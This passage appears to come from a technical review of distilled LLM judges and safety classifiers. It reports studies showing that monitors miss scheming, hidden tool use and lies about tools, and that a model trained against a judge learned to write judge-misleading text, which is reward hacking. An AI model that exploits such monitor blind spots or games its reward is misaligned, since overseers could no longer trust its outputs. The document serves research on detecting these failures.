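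To measure the bias for a pair of judges, let a₁ be the win rate that the first judge gives its own student and b₁ the win rate that the second judge gives that same student. Define a₂ and b₂ in the same way for the second judge's student. The leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{leakage}=\frac12\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{a_2-b_2}{a_2+b_2}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

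| Judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The bias was large for every pair that included Gemini and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair, because it compares them only with each other. If GPT-4o and Llama have the same preferences, they will favour the same students, and their shared bias won't show up in the score.

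The bias grew with the share of model-written text in the student's training data. It was stronger on subjective questions and strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often, such as format, and that the related judge rewards these features.

The proposal could easily create the same problem. If one language model labels the training examples for the fact, code and safety classifiers, and the operator's chatbot was also trained on that model's text, all three classifiers may overrate the chatbot's style. A judge distilled from them would then learn the same bias and so agree with them on held-back cases.

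### Independently trained teachers

Suppose K teachers answer the same question, each has a bias with variance τ², and the correlation between any two biases is ρ. The variance of their average bias is

$$\tau^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Three teachers with independent errors reduce the variance to a third of τ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three teachers reduce it only to two thirds, and adding more can't reduce it below half. Making the teachers more independent can therefore help more than adding new ones. Developers could start from different base models, take labels from different language models and have people label some of the cases.

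This works only if several teachers judge each case. Under routing, one safety teacher supervises every safety case, so its bias passes to the judge in full.

Token-by-token distillation needs teachers that closely match the student, so it also conflicts with using independent teachers. Training the judge's verdict on a small classifier's probability avoids this conflict. Nobody appears to have tested whether independent classifiers reduce this kind of bias in a distilled judge.

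Disagreement between teachers is a poor guide to their errors. If three safety classifiers all rate a chatbot's answers as 0.2 safer than they are, the classifiers still agree perfectly. Li and Cai prove that no number of predictions on unlabelled cases can reveal an error that all the teachers share. They construct two situations that look identical without true labels, but the best weights for two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first situation and 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

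Choosing the weights doesn't take many labels. With n labels, K teachers and plenty of unlabelled cases, the expected loss from imperfect weights is at most about (K − 1)/n on the scale of the Brier score. For three teachers and 200 labels, that is 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the judge's size, but the result covers only linear students.

### Cases unlike the training data

A general judge has to handle questions that none of its teachers covered, and early trained judges were bad at this. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters on one another's benchmarks. All four were roughly comparable to GPT-4 on tests that resembled their own training data, and much worse on others. Prometheus, which was trained to grade single answers, was right only 25% of the time when it chose between two answers,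 and 54% when it graded each one separately. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the same pairs.

The judges also tended to choose polished answers over correct ones. On four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer looked better, they chose the right one between 17% and 47% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Huang and colleagues tested two judges with and without instructions to judge one quality, such as factual accuracy, and the instructions made almost no difference.

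Huang and colleagues conclude that training turns a judge into a classifier for one task. They trained one copy of a language model to write its verdicts, another copy to return a label directly, and a small encoder. The three models' verdicts matched each other with F1 scores of 83 to 85, but matched GPT-4's with scores of only 64 to 65. Models that learn from the same labels would tend to agree anyway, so the failure to follow new instructions is better evidence for the conclusion. That failure is also more worrying for the proposal, because the proposal's main reason for building a general judge is that it can apply newly written criteria.

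To remedy this, they sent the judge's least confident cases to GPT-4. The combination matched GPT-4's accuracy at about half the cost, which shows one practical use for a judge with reliable probabilities.

Later judges are less narrow, but the problem remains. RM-OPD's distilled judge slightly improved on its starting model in ordinary chat, which none of its teachers had trained on, and the conceptual reasoning judge kept its gains in Mandarin. But Singh and colleagues found that the largest of their three judges lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar questions. They also found that retraining on newer models' answers added up to 7.6 percentage points for judges that learned from pairs of good and bad judgments, but little for those that learned by imitating good judgments. For two of the three judges, continuing to train the old judge on newer answers worked almost as well as starting again.

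Small classifiers can also learn shortcuts that work only on their training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to recognise a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, using answers from that model and from the original. The classifier may learn to recognise any additional training, harmful or not. To prevent this, the developer also needs answers from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Even then, if the examples never include a program that runs whatever text a user types in, the classifier may label such a program safe.

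Giving the specialist to a larger model as a tool may not help. A confident but wrong score could lead the larger model to abandon a correct tentative judgment. The larger model accounts for nearly all the cost, so adding the specialist would save little money unless the larger model then finished in fewer steps.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Commercial safety classifiers are hard to test on unfamiliar failures, because their developers may have trained them on almost every known kind. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data to use for testing. They set each classifier's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

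They then added two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. The first uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text improbable. The second uses the classifier's internal activations h. It calculates their average μ and covariance Σ over safe training conversations, and then the *Mahalanobis distance* of a new conversation:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

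This measures distance in standard deviations. If safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 unit in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 unit counts as 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

The table shows the share of failures caught by a 9-billion-parameter classifier, alone and with both detectors.

| Failure | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% |
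| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The average over the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Feng and colleagues report 38.8% and 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar failures. The detectors helped most with failures the classifier already caught fairly often. They hardly helped with tools and code, partly because a single false statement about a tool barely changes the average perplexity of a long conversation.

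Five classifiers together did slightly worse than one, at 29.5%, because their scores were highly correlated. This limit follows from the variance formula, and it suggests that several copies of one specialist are a poor defence against new failures. Size was also a poor defence, since in another family of models a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with a detector did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger without a detector.

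The detectors raise false alarms because unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the share of failures caught.

An alternative is to train on broader data. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one. They compared it with a set of six classifiers, each trained on one of those six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The broad classifier did much better on hidden tool use and scheming but about the same on most other kinds. Broader training data therefore sometimes helps with new kinds of failure, but a developer can't rely on it.

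During distillation, a detector could pick out the cases where a teacher's probability is least trustworthy, so that people can label them or the developer can leave them out. Once the judge is in use, the detector could send unfamiliar answers to a person. Its score should stay separate from the judge's probability, though. Feng and colleagues add the detector's score to the classifier's, which is fine for ranking conversations, but the sum is no longer a probability.

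### Training another model against the judge

The hardest use for a judge is as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested distilled judges in this role. The "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples.

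Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges to copy the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the small judge's score and s is the gold-standard judge's. They then used each small judge's scores as the reward for training other models, and had the gold-standard judge rate those models' answers to new prompts.

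The table shows what happened in each judge's training and how closely the judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on held-back cases, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Small judge | Agreement | Did the trained models get high gold-standard ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | No |
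| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied first | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied first | 85.9 | Yes |

A judge's agreement didn't predict how the gold-standard judge would rate the resulting models. The judge with the highest agreement led to poorly rated models, and two judges with almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, led to opposite results.

Models trained against a judge that didn't reason received nearly perfect scores from that judge, but their gold-standard ratings eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it.

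High ratings from the gold-standard judge didn't always mean good answers. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one highly rated model and found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that misleads judges about the quality of its answers, and it did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions several times didn't stop it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public creative writing benchmark. With only 8 billion parameters, the model scored 89.6% on that benchmark, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3.

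One likely explanation is that the small judge copied the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Text that misled the small judge then misled the large one too, so the ratings stayed high. If so, more faithful distillation makes a judge harder to exploit only in ways its teacher would detect.

Held-back cases can fail to reveal such a weakness. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 gets an undeserved 9 from the judge while the rest average 6, a test set of 738 cases, the number Liu and colleagues used, has a 48% chance of containing no such answer. One or two would barely affect the agreement. But a training run that samples a million answers will include about a thousand of them and make each one more likely.

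The same example shows why a penalty on change may not be enough. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) its reward and β the weight of a KL penalty, the best policy for the combined objective is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.3, a reward advantage of 3 points multiplies the odds of the overrated answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises their share from 0.1% to about 96%. A larger β would prevent this, but it would also suppress most of the improvement the developer wants.

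A small classifier is a judge that doesn't reason, so these results count against the first view of how to build a judge, at least where the judge serves as a reward. They don't rule out using a small classifier as a reward in every setting. Agnihotri and Kapoor's classifier was a good reward for mathematics, where each problem had a definite answer that a longer or more persuasive solution couldn't change. Liu and colleagues studied open-ended requests and kept each judge fixed throughout training.

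A developer could update the judge regularly by having people label a sample of the highest-scoring answers, retraining the specialists on the mistakes and distilling the judge again. The developer could also withhold one specialist from the reward and use it only as a check. If the judge's scores rise while that specialist's stay flat, the model being trained has probably started to exploit the judge. The check is weaker if the judge and the specialist learned from the same labels. GPT-4.1's failure shows that even a judge that played no part in the training can fail on the same text, although GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Until someone tests these defences on a distilled judge, developers should do a trial run before any large one and have people read the highest-scoring answers.
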